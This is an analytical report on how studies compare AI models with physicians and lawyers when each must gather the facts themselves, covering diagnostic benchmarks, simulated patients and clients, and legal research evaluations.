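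The result is also relevant to tests that use simulated patients, like Johri and colleagues'. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real people did. The simulated users' scores at naming conditions in each scenario were also unrelated to real people's scores. Johri's simulated patients had an easier job, since they only had to answer questions, not reach a conclusion. But if they were more forthcoming than real patients, GPT-4 would lose more than the measured 19.3 points with real ones.

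Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking patients for missing information. The study also had no clinicians interview the participants. A nurse on a telephone advice line would presumably lose some accuracy too, because the same people would be just as unsure what to mention, but she would be used to asking about what patients leave out.

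## How do models and physicians compare when both must gather the information?

A handful of studies have required both models and physicians to gather information. Both start with little more than a complaint and have to ask for the rest. The difference between their scores is the end-to-end gap in the inflation formula. In nearly all of these studies, a program or an actor answers the questions. One study used real patients, but it gave the doctors far more to work with than the AI.

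### Asking a gatekeeper for each finding

Nori and colleagues, at Microsoft, built their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark from 304 clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases from 2017 to 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The physician or model can then ask about the history and examination, order tests, or give a single final diagnosis, which ends the case.

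The gatekeeper is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which can see the diagnosis and follows rules that physicians devised. It refuses vague requests, so a participant has to order, for example, a complete blood count rather than "blood work". If one test would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper gives the result only to a participant who orders that exact test.

The researchers kept the 56 newest cases for the final test, partly because many appeared after the models' training data ended. The physicians were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience.

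| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. Costs are estimated from one American health system's price list, plus $300 for each visit. o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians, but higher spending doesn't fully explain its lead, since GPT-4o spent slightly less than they did and was right more than twice as often.

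The physicians' 20% score doesn't reflect how they would do at work, because the study didn't let them refer anyone or look anything up. In practice, a generalist who saw the woman with the bleeding tonsil would send her to a specialist. The gatekeeper also answers in the language of medical notes, so the physicians couldn't use any skill they had at reading patients.

o3's lead of 59 points is much larger than the 13 points by which AMIE led unaided physicians on first diagnoses when McDuff and colleagues supplied the case. The models probably account for much of the difference, because o3 is about two years newer. But the cases differ too. The gatekeeper still has the later scans and biopsies, which McDuff and colleagues cut out, for anyone who thinks to order them. Someone who gathers information well can therefore end up knowing more than the readers of the supplied case did, which may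 be one reason why o3 did so well here.

In pilot tests, participants often requested results that the published case didn't contain. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but participants could infer from this that the original doctors hadn't pursued that line of investigation. Nori and colleagues then had the gatekeeper invent results that fitted the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussion, they decided that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

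That review looked for hints, but results can also be unrealistically tidy without giving a hint. The gatekeeper has the diagnosis when it makes up a result, so the result may fit the disease better than a real laboratory's would. Tidy results would help whoever orders the most tests, which in this study was o3. Every case also ends in a published diagnosis, so the benchmark can't show how often a participant who orders many tests would find a disease in a healthy person.

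The grading is less of a worry, although o3 graded the answers, including its own. Physicians independently graded 56 answers from Microsoft's most accurate system and 56 from the human participants. They disagreed with o3 on only five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict.

### Interviewing the same patient actors

Google has run several studies in which AMIE and primary care doctors interview patient actors. The text-chat study was randomised and used 159 cases, and the actors were not told whether they were typing to a doctor or to AMIE. AMIE also made diagnoses from the doctors' interviews.

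AMIE diagnosed about as well from the doctors' interviews as from its own, so the doctors had evidently asked enough. The missing score is S(A, H), how well doctors would diagnose from AMIE's interviews. If they had done better than with their own interviews, AMIE's questions would have helped them, even though the doctors' questions had gathered enough for AMIE.

As with the Boston emergency records, working from text alone probably hurt the doctors' performance more than AMIE's. In the later video study, the doctors could see and hear the actors, and AMIE still diagnosed more accurately. But even video left out much of what a doctor learns in person, because an actor can imitate breathlessness but not a swollen liver.

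In a third study, on treatment, AMIE and 21 primary care physicians each looked after patient actors by text chat over three visits, in 100 scenarios from five specialties. Graders rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate at the first visit in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* (2026). Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (2026) gives figures of 98% and 81% for the third visit.

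Some of this gap comes from how detailed the plans were. Topol gives an example in which the physician recommended an antibiotic without naming one, while AMIE specified amoxicillin, the dose and the number of days, and included a reminder to check for penicillin allergy. The physician would have had to decide all of that to write a real prescription. Graders judged AMIE's treatments precise in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 67%. A form with boxes for the drug, dose and duration might have removed much of that difference.

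AMIE also had a library of more than 600 clinical guidelines to consult, and the scenarios reflected similar British guidance. This would be a fair advantage in practice, since an AI can have the guidelines open at every visit, but it makes the study weak evidence of how well AMIE questions patients. The Decoder adds that AMIE's specialised design greatly improved the older Gemini model it was built on but barely improved a newer one, so a current general-purpose model might do about as well without that design.

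### A simulated hospital record

Hospital doctors do much of their work by ordering tests and waiting for results, which a conversation with an actor leaves out. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), by Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues in Germany, describes an evaluation that includes ordering tests. Their system, MIRA, runs mainly on GPT-4o and works inside a copy of a hospital's electronic record system.

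The cases are 574 real emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Each had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. MIRA first chats with a simulated patient, a language model that answers from the hospital's written history of the illness. MIRA then requests examination findings, blood tests, cultures and scans, choosing from more than 85,000 options, and finally makes a diagnosis, prescribes and admits the patient. The system returns the earliest recorded result for each request, or "N/A" if the hospital never did the test.

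Physicians worked through 311 of these cases with the same simulated patient and tools, using a point-and-click screen. MIRA could take at most 20 turns, while the physicians had no limit. The first group had four residents and two specialists. The journal's referees objected that this was a weak standard for claims about "human physicians", so the researchers recruited a second group of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience. These physicians went through the same cases without knowing which diseases the team had chosen.

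MIRA was right in 87.8% of the 311 cases, the board-certified physicians in 78.1% and the mixed group in 71.1%. (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, credits the 78.1% to a panel of six physicians, but it belongs to the four.)

MIRA's score also appears as 87.1%, apparently because its total differs by two cases between its comparisons with the board-certified physicians and with the mixed group. In the counts Kather published in the supplement, MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the board-certified physicians alone in 18. That net lead of 30 fits 273 correct answers out of 311 for MIRA (87.8%) and 243 for the physicians (78.1%). Against the mixed group, the counts are 64 and 14, and the net lead of 50 fits 271 correct answers for MIRA (87.1%) and 221 for the group. The two-case difference may come from separate grading and is too small to matter.

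The same counts show where MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians came from.

| Condition | Cases | Only MIRA right | Only physicians right | MIRA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
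| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 | 10 |

MIRA's lead was among the largest on pneumonia and urinary tract infection, which everyone found hard. The counts don't support the claim by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), that the gap was smallest for those two conditions and that conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, drove most of the lead. No single condition has enough cases to be sure of its gap, though the overall lead is very unlikely to be chance.

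### Who ordered which tests

Xing's other, stronger objection is that MIRA gathered more information, which could by itself explain its higher accuracy. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the Boston hospital had recorded, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians and 34.6% for the mixed group. One of the referees similarly argued that an agent that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is expensive and not necessarily intelligent.

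Kather replied that MIRA still ordered only about half of what the hospital had, and that the extra orders were cheap blood tests. A laboratory can run more of these on a sample it already has. The physicians ordered more scans, which cost more and can expose patients to radiation. In 130 of the 311 cases, the board-certified physicians ordered more scans that the hospital hadn't done than MIRA did, while MIRA ordered more in only 22.

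Deciding what to order is part of gathering information, so an end-to-end comparison should credit MIRA for ordering useful blood tests. It is less clear whether the physicians ordered tests as they would at work. They ordered only 28.3% of the blood tests that the hospital's own doctors ordered for the same patients. Some of that gap arises because hospitals run standard panels on nearly everyone who comes in, whether or not a doctor has thought about each value. In the simulation, no nurse draws blood on arrival, so physicians have to request those tests themselves.

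The physicians also skipped steps that doctors hardly ever skip at a bedside. In 36 cases MIRA requested the physical examination when the board-certified physician didn't, and the reverse happened in only seven. A doctor standing beside someone with severe stomach pain will press on the stomach, but the physicians had not had years to form the habit of asking for a list of findings on a screen.

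The same pattern was stronger for home medicines. The task included recording them, and the simulated patient would list them if asked. MIRA recorded 95.2% of these medicines and the board-certified physicians 12.5%, even when "continue home medications" counted as a full answer. Kather attributes this to emergency department practice, where doctors often leave the list for the ward to complete, rather than to poorer skill. If so, the physicians may have taken similar shortcuts with the blood tests.

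The "N/A" replies may have disadvantaged the physicians more than MIRA. The physicians all worked in Germany, while the patients were in Boston. Kather's supplement acknowledges that the choice between an ultrasound and a CT scan can depend on local equipment and expertise as much as on reasoning. A physician who sensibly ordered an ultrasound for a patient whom the Boston team had sent for CT got no result. The physicians ordered many more scans that weren't in the records than MIRA did, so they would have had this problem more often. They could then order the CT, but it isn't clear how many did.

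MIMIC-IV has been available to researchers for years, and GPT-4o may have been trained on some of it. That could raise MIRA's accuracy but not the physicians'. The researchers acknowledged this possibility after a referee asked them to.

### How faithful are the simulated patients?

All the results so far depend on who or what plays the patient. The referee who raised this concern most strongly called MIRA's simulated patient a "perfect historian". Doctors write up a history afterward as a coherent story, so a language model answering from it will probably be clearer and more orderly than a real patient in pain.

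To check the simulated patient, the researchers asked it rephrased versions of questions from real conversations, and a physician found that the answers agreed in 99.4% of 622 pairs. They read all 933 conversations that MIRA and the two groups of physicians had held, and the patient never revealed the diagnosis. It also resisted 880 attempts to trick it. In a sample of 80 conversations, fewer than half of the patient's statements were relevant to the diagnosis, so it was not just reciting the important facts.

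These checks rule out cheating, but they don't address the referee's objection. A patient who gives the same answer to a reworded question 99.4% of the time is the perfect historian the referee had in mind, whereas real patients change their minds about when their pain began.

The researchers also made some patients anxious, some convinced that they had cancer and some able to speak only French or German, and MIRA remained accurate. These runs changed the patients' mood or language but kept the symptoms recorded in the notes. No physicians took part, so the experiment can't show whether difficult patients would have reduced their accuracy more or less than MIRA's.

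Kather's main defence is that MIRA and the physicians talked to the same patient, so an overly clear patient helps both. This would settle the matter if both gained equally, but physicians may gain less. Much of their training goes into getting a usable story from someone who is frightened or rambling, and that skill matters less when the patient is clear. Bean and colleagues' experiment with members of the public gives some reason to take this concern seriously, since language models playing the users did far better than the real people had. Nobody has yet measured whether doctors or models lose more when the patient is confused rather than clear.

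Human actors also have limits as stand-ins for patients. Kather notes that AMIE's actors included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who would probably describe symptoms more clearly than most patients, and that they worked from scripts containing the diagnosis. Actors bring a voice, a face and some improvisation, while a language model costs much less and can play hundreds of patients the same way each time.

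The two research teams also disagree about missing results. Nori and colleagues stopped using "Not Available" and invented results instead, because "Not Available" hinted at what the original doctors had suspected. Kather's team kept "N/A" because an invented result could be wrong in ways that are hard to check, particularly for a patient who takes 26 medicines. Doctors also sometimes have to go on without a result, for example when a hospital machine is out of order. Invented results may be cleaner than real ones, but answering "N/A" penalises anyone who reasons differently from the original doctors. Researchers could run the same cases both ways to see whether the gap between doctors and models changes.

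### Newer models in primary care

GPT-4o and o3 are now old models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) tested four current ones, along with Doctorina, a commercial system for patients, and eight physicians. The physicians, five specialists and three residents, practise or train in family or internal medicine in Poland. All of them consulted in Polish with the same 150 invented primary care patients. They chose their own questions and decided when to stop, then gave a diagnosis, a plan for tests and a first treatment.

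| | Right first diagnosis | Score for planned tests | Score for first treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Every model did better than the physicians on all three measures, though Gemini's lead on treatment was under two points. Doctorina led by 25 points on diagnosis (confidence interval 18 to 33). It beat each of the eight physicians by 7 to 47 points on the cases that physician had seen. The physicians' accuracy fell from 63.9% on the simplest cases to 36.7% on the most complex, while Doctorina's stayed around 80%, although the most complex group had only 15 cases.

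The size of the lead is open to doubt, partly because most of the researchers work for Doctorina's developer. The patients were also invented, so no later illness could prove a diagnosis right or wrong, and the answer key is whatever each case's author had in mind. In eight cases all five AI systems disagreed with the key, and in seven of those so did every physician who saw the case. Those cases may be hard, or the key may be wrong.

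The ranking of the models is also less certain than it appears in the table. Doctorina went through the cases twice, and on about one case in seven it was right in one run and wrong in the other. Reviewers also graded the four general-purpose models in a separate batch from Doctorina and the physicians. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 25 points, and the general-purpose models did well without Doctorina's extra components.

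Eight physicians are too few to represent the profession, and MIRA's better group had only four. Meincke and colleagues used a far larger human baseline, about 14,000 student runs of a clinical simulation. But beating students doesn't show that a model matches experts.

### Real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* comes closest to an end-to-end comparison with real patients. It ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston. A hundred adults chatted by text with AMIE, by then built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. An internist watched each chat by screen sharing, ready to step in, but never had to. The internist talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

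Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, and among the first three in 75%. Three clinicians, who didn't know which list came from whom, found AMIE's and the doctors' lists about equally good. They also found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the treatment plans were, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

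The doctors had much more information than AMIE. They had the patient's record and the appointment itself, usually with a chance to examine the patient, and they could order tests. Before the visit, each doctor also received the transcript of AMIE's interview and a summary that included its possible diagnoses, so the doctors may have read AMIE's diagnoses before listing their own, which evaluators then compared with AMIE's.

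That makes the tie on diagnosis hard to interpret. AMIE may have done remarkably well with nothing but a chat, or the doctors may have done well because AMIE had prepared them. The 90% may also be too high, because some of the final diagnoses in the charts came from doctors who had read AMIE's list, which could have influenced what they looked for and wrote down. A group of patients whose doctors didn't see the transcript would have helped to settle both questions, but the study had only one arm because it was designed to test whether AMIE was safe and workable.

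The result on treatment plans is easier to interpret because the researchers didn't show the doctors AMIE's plan. The doctors' plans were more practical, plausibly because they knew what the patient had already tried and what the clinic could arrange, and because an examination can make a scan unnecessary. AMIE had none of this information, so the study doesn't establish whether its plans were less practical because it lacked information or because it lacked judgement.

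Xing contrasts this result with the three-visit study and objects that Google went back to simulation without addressing what had happened in the clinic. The objection is a little unfair, because a version of the three-visit study was public in March 2025, before the first clinic patient had enrolled. But the contrast still matters, because AMIE's plans looked better than the doctors' in a study that used actors and graders who worked from guidelines, while the doctors' plans for real patients looked better on the points that depend most on knowing the patient and the clinic.

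The patients in the clinic were also easier cases than many. Each had a single complaint, which the clinic's staff had already decided was not an emergency. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and it required patients to speak English and use a computer instead of a phone. AMIE's 90% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with unselected patients.

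Other work with real patients doesn't test this question. For example, OpenAI and Penda Health have put an AI system into clinics, where it flags possible mistakes to clinicians who have already seen the patient and make the decisions. Topol would like a large randomised trial comparing AI alone, doctors alone and the two together, but he doesn't expect one soon because the models are changing quickly and the trial would be expensive.

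### Which way does the inflation go?

None of these studies also tested both its physicians and its models on the complete cases, so none provides all four scores in the inflation formula. They still limit how large the inflation could be, because a model that already scores highly when it must gather the information has little to gain from being given it.

On the emergency cases, MIRA was already right 87.8% of the time, so a complete file could add at most 12 points to its score, compared with up to 22 for the board-certified physicians. The physicians might have gained most of that, judging by one check. When a referee questioned the recorded diagnoses, the researchers had another board-certified physician review the full first-day information for 90 of the cases, and that physician agreed with the record every time. If the four physicians had done as well with the same files, MIRA would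 have had no lead in a vignette study of these patients, compared with 10 points in the simulation. Inflation would then be about −10 points or lower.

That estimate relies on one physician, who had an easier task if the recorded diagnosis was visible, because agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than reaching one. But the estimate is consistent with the large loss among the internists studied by Nendaz and colleagues.

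Whether inflation is positive or negative is less clear on the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, because it depends on which version of the case counts as the vignette. Complete files could raise o3's score by at most 21 points, so inflation must be negative if they would have raised the physicians' score from 20% to more than about 41%. The physicians probably would have passed 41% if they had seen the biopsy results, but perhaps not with the shortened cases that McDuff and colleagues used. Unaided physicians in that study included the right diagnosis only 33.6% of the time, even with up to ten guesses.

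The simulations give little support to the idea that models outperform doctors in diagnosis because they are given the information. Models lose accuracy, sometimes a lot, when they have to ask for it, but the doctors in these experiments seem to lose at least as much. Models still outperformed doctors in the gatekeeper cases, in consultations with actors by text and by video, and in the simulated hospital.

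The weak point in these comparisons is S(H, H), the doctors' score when they gather the information themselves. Each simulation took away things that doctors use, such as seeing the patient, reading old records, asking a colleague or checking on the patient the next day. A doctor who loses 20 points at a keyboard may lose far fewer in a clinic. That difference could explain all of MIRA's 10-point margin, but not the 59-point margin in Microsoft's benchmark, although a generalist would have referred those cases to someone else. In the one study where doctors had real patients and their usual resources, the doctors and the AI did equally well on diagnosis, but the doctors had read the AI's notes.

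## What are models and lawyers given in legal comparisons?

Suppose a tenant named Dana tells a legal aid lawyer, "My landlord won't give me my deposit back." A law exam might describe the same dispute in a paragraph. Dana rented a flat for a year and paid a deposit of $1,800. The heating failed in January, and the landlord didn't repair it until March. She moved out on 31 May and gave him her new address in writing that day. On 11 July he sent her a list of damage to the carpet and kept the whole deposit. Under local law, a landlord who doesn't return the deposit or list the damage within 30 days must return all of it. The exam question is whether Dana gets her money back.

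Most law students would count 41 days and say yes. Dana's lawyer has to work out that the dates matter and then find them. Dana thinks the dispute is about whether her dog ruined the carpet, so she has brought photographs of it and thrown away the envelope with the postmark. She may not mention that she withheld February's rent because of the heating, which the landlord could try to deduct. She may also have signed a form at the final inspection without reading it. The landlord has that form, the invoice for the carpet and his own version of when he posted the letter.

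The exam paragraph is a fact pattern, the legal equivalent of a curated vignette. A judge may receive something similar as stipulated facts, which both sides have agreed not to dispute. A lawyer reviewing a contract or a witness's testimony receives a less tidy set of documents, but someone has still chosen them.

Facts such as when Dana moved out come from people and their papers, while the 30-day rule is in a statute that anyone can look up. Some comparisons of AI with lawyers make both search for the law, but almost none make them find the facts.

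### Exam questions and fixed case files

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that models already write answers that pass law exams. But exam grades are a rough measure; when 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), professors chose between two answers instead of grading them. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, all teaching contract law from the same textbook, wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours. The Stanford-led researchers selected 40. Ten were hypotheticals, short fact patterns like Dana's, and the rest were about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines or policy.

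Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM each answered all 40, and NotebookLM could also consult the textbook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They also marked 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI's.

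The professors had been told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. That is realistic for office hours, but it means the study compares AI with professors' quick answers rather than their considered ones. In office hours, professors can also ask a confused student to clarify, which neither the professors nor the models could do here. The researchers told the models to write about as much as the professors had. Longer answers still tended to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI's lead.

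Gemini won 74% of its comparisons with professors on hypotheticals and 77% on questions about particular cases or statutes. Supplying the textbook didn't seem to help NotebookLM, which lost about 60% of its direct comparisons with Gemini and did barely better on questions that the textbook answered than on others. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may not have needed a textbook for first-year contract law, or that NotebookLM may have had trouble finding the relevant passages in a whole textbook.

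The study is good evidence that AI explains contract law to students at least as well as most professors do in a few minutes. Newer models probably do better. When the researchers had another language model judge the answers, Claude Opus 4.7 came first and every model beat the professors on average. But the hypotheticals supplied the facts, so the study didn't test whether the models or the professors would have asked for them, as a lawyer would need to ask Dana about the postmark.

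In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran also gave GPT-4o a fixed file, from a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the file differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were little affected by sympathy for the defendant, while the judges' decisions were affected by sympathy and little affected by precedent.

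This isn't evidence of parity, because the two behaved differently and the experiment doesn't show which behaved better. The fixed file is less of a problem here than it would be in most legal work, because appeal judges normally work from a record compiled by a lower court and rarely hear witnesses. A judge at Dana's trial might have to decide whether to believe her or the landlord about the date of the letter, and wouldn't have to if the file stated the date.

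### Work on supplied documents

Vals AI's *Industry Reports* compared four legal AI tools with lawyers in February 2025. Vals AI tests AI products, and at least one of the tools' makers was its customer. It let the makers choose their tasks and withdraw from any of them before publication. The results are therefore best read as claims from within the industry, although some are unflattering to the tools.

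In Vals AI's comparison, law firms supplied the questions, documents and reference answers. Vals AI hired lawyers through a legal services company, which gave them the work as if it came from an ordinary client. The lawyers had two weeks and received the same instructions and documents as the AI tools, including some documents that were hundreds of pages long. A language model marked the lawyers' and tools' answers against a checklist for each question.

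| Task | Lawyers | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from documents | 71.1% | 64.0% to 75.1% |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 72.7% to 94.8% |
| Summarising a document | 50.3% | 58.9% to 77.2% |
| Answering questions about a court transcript | 53.7% | 64.8% to 77.8% |
| Listing events in order | 80.2% | 66.9% to 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking up changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 53.6% to 65.0% |
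| Searching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The lawyers often lost points by being brief. Asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, they correctly said yes but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach. All four tools mentioned this. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers may have been brief because, unlike in their normal work, they didn't know who would read the answer or why. Supplying only the document can therefore lower the lawyers' scores too, because it leaves out what they would have learned from the client.

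Only the task in the last row of the table required participants to find the documents. Law firms wrote 100 questions about US companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, which publishes them in a database called EDGAR. The firms deliberately supplied no documents. One question asked for the last day shareholders of a certain fund could sell their holdings on the New York Stock Exchange's Arca market. A lawyer had to work out that the date would be in a supplement to the fund's prospectus, and then find the supplement.

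The lawyers led on the EDGAR questions, scoring 70.1% against 55.2% for Oliver, the only tool left in the comparison. Harvey, whose assistant had the top AI score on five of the other tasks, had signed up for this one but withdrew.

The lawyers scored 70.1% both on the EDGAR questions and on the questions about a supplied document. Oliver scored 74.0% when it was given the document and 55.2% when it had to search. By the formula for inflation, supplying the document raised Oliver's score relative to the lawyers' by about 19 points.

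This is the closest any of these legal comparisons comes to providing all four scores, but it is weak evidence. The two tasks used different questions, and the document task had only 30. The lawyers could use Google and the regulator's own search page, while some tools may not have had access to every type of filing. Vals AI also sent the tools only the question, although some products let users narrow a search by type of filing. The lawyers also led by about 15 points on redlining, where the documents were supplied, so searching wasn't the tools' only weakness. Oliver came out in September 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current AI agents can find.

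### Searching for the law

Eight months later, AI did better than lawyers on a task that involved searching. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The questions again came from law firms, and Vals AI later dropped one because of an error. The lawyers worked for a US firm, were used to doing legal research for clients, and could use any tool except generative AI.

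At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had written it. Half the score was for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%.

The AI products had to find the relevant statutes and court decisions themselves, so this is evidence that they can both find and interpret legal sources. But each question specified the jurisdiction to search, with instructions such as "Search federal case law to answer this question." Vals AI acknowledges that the study may therefore not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. The dropped question specified the wrong jurisdiction, but three of the four products noticed the mistake and answered under the right law, as the lawyers did.

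Neither the lawyers nor the AI products could get answers to follow-up questions. The results were more mixed when a question was vague about which sources to consult, and Vals AI thinks lawyers can fill in such context. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, a commentary on the study, notes that most of the questions seemed to be direct ones that had a single answer and took a lawyer less than an hour. An example might be how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Dana's lawyer would know to ask that only after learning that the landlord had sent a list, and when.

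The size of the AI's lead is also less clear than it seems. According to Vals AI, the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. These figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the overall scores show a lead of between 5 and 9. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, for example by counting only the best product on each question, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

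The comparisons so far supplied different parts of the work.

| Comparison | The facts | The law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Supplied, where the question needed any | From memory, except for NotebookLM | Professors preferred AI answers about 75% of the time |
| Posner and Saran | Supplied | Supplied | GPT-4o followed precedent; judges followed sympathy |
| Vals AI, document tasks | In supplied documents | Mostly not needed | AI ahead on four tasks, level on one, behind on one |
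| Vals AI, company filings | In public filings, to be found | Mostly not needed | Lawyers 70.1%, AI 55.2% |
| Vals AI, legal research | Supplied, where the question needed any | To be found, in a named jurisdiction | AI 74% to 78%, lawyers 69% |

Only the company filings required models or lawyers to look for facts, and those facts were public and in writing. None of these comparisons required them to get facts from a person.

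### Interviewing a simulated client

Since 2025, researchers have built several tests in which a model must question a client. In *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (2025), a model plays the lawyer, interviews a client played by another model, and then drafts the complaint that starts a lawsuit. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) contains 508 exercises based on Chinese judgments and legal articles. In some, the model advises a member of the public or interviews a client before drafting a court document. In others, it acts as the judge and runs a whole trial.

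Jia and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best scored below 60% overall. GPT-4o correctly answered 69.7% of yes-or-no questions in conversations about the law in general, but only 55.9% in conversations about a particular incident, where it had to ask for the details. The two sets of questions were different, so having to ask may not explain the gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a better measure of the loss in *LexPilot* by testing ten models on the same cases with and without the key facts. They used 432 Chinese civil judgments to produce two versions of each client's conversation with a lawyer. One contained the facts as the client would tell them. The other left out the facts that decided the dispute, and two legal experts checked that nobody could reach a firm conclusion without them. The models had to predict whether the court had supported,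 partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims.

In a third condition, a model started from the incomplete version and could ask a simulated client up to three questions, one at a time. The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than a smaller error does.

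| Model | Incomplete facts | Incomplete facts, with questions allowed | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| Average of all ten | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.510 |

When key facts were missing, the models recovered only about a quarter of their lost score by asking questions. On average, they scored 23.84% lower when they had to ask than when they were given the complete facts.

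Asking questions helped Claude Opus 5 only when the questions brought out the missing facts. Its score was 0.557 when they did and 0.386 when they didn't, which is worse than if it had asked nothing. The three models in the table were worst at asking about sums of money. In Dana's case, a model might not ask how old the carpet was, which affects how much the landlord could charge for it.

The simulated clients answered willingly, and their accounts lacked only the facts that mattered, so real interviews would probably be harder. Real clients may also leave out a lot. Zhang and colleagues showed 16 undergraduates real cases for two minutes each, then had them write to a legal assistant as if they were the client, without the cases in front of them. The eight without legal training included 68.1% of the key facts, and the eight law students included 86.6%.

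Models that are free to answer as they like often don't ask for missing information. When GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models were given incomplete accounts from that exercise, they said that they lacked necessary information in only 4% to 7% of cases, and predicted the verdict outright in 34% to 41%. In one case a farmer had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate his crops, and both had signed a settlement with the police. The neighbour later took the farmer's cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely" sue, although he hadn't said whether the settlement gave her the cornstalks.

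### Clients who are wrong about their own case

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept a client's mistaken view of the dispute. It used 461 published cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from US federal courts. For each case, legal experts wrote down what the client believed and what the court found. The two accounts differed on about 69% of the facts. That share would be lower in ordinary consultations, because all of these disputes had been fought out in court.

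Each model had up to ten exchanges with a simulated client, who knew only the client's version of events, and then wrote a legal memo. Other language models graded the interview and memo against rubrics written by the experts. GPT-5.5 ranked first among 26 models. It covered 84% of the facts but satisfied only 58% of the rubrics for questions the lawyer should have asked, and it scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

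A model could collect a client's facts and still misunderstand the case. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported everything in its memo. But it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. It scored zero on the legal issues that the experts thought decisive. A model could make the same mistake with Dana by writing a careful memo about carpet damage and never asking when the letter arrived.

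The researchers also ran every case with four kinds of client. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Their performance fell less with clients who argued with the lawyer, perhaps because people who argue reveal more. A test that used only cooperative clients would therefore overstate how well models do with the others.

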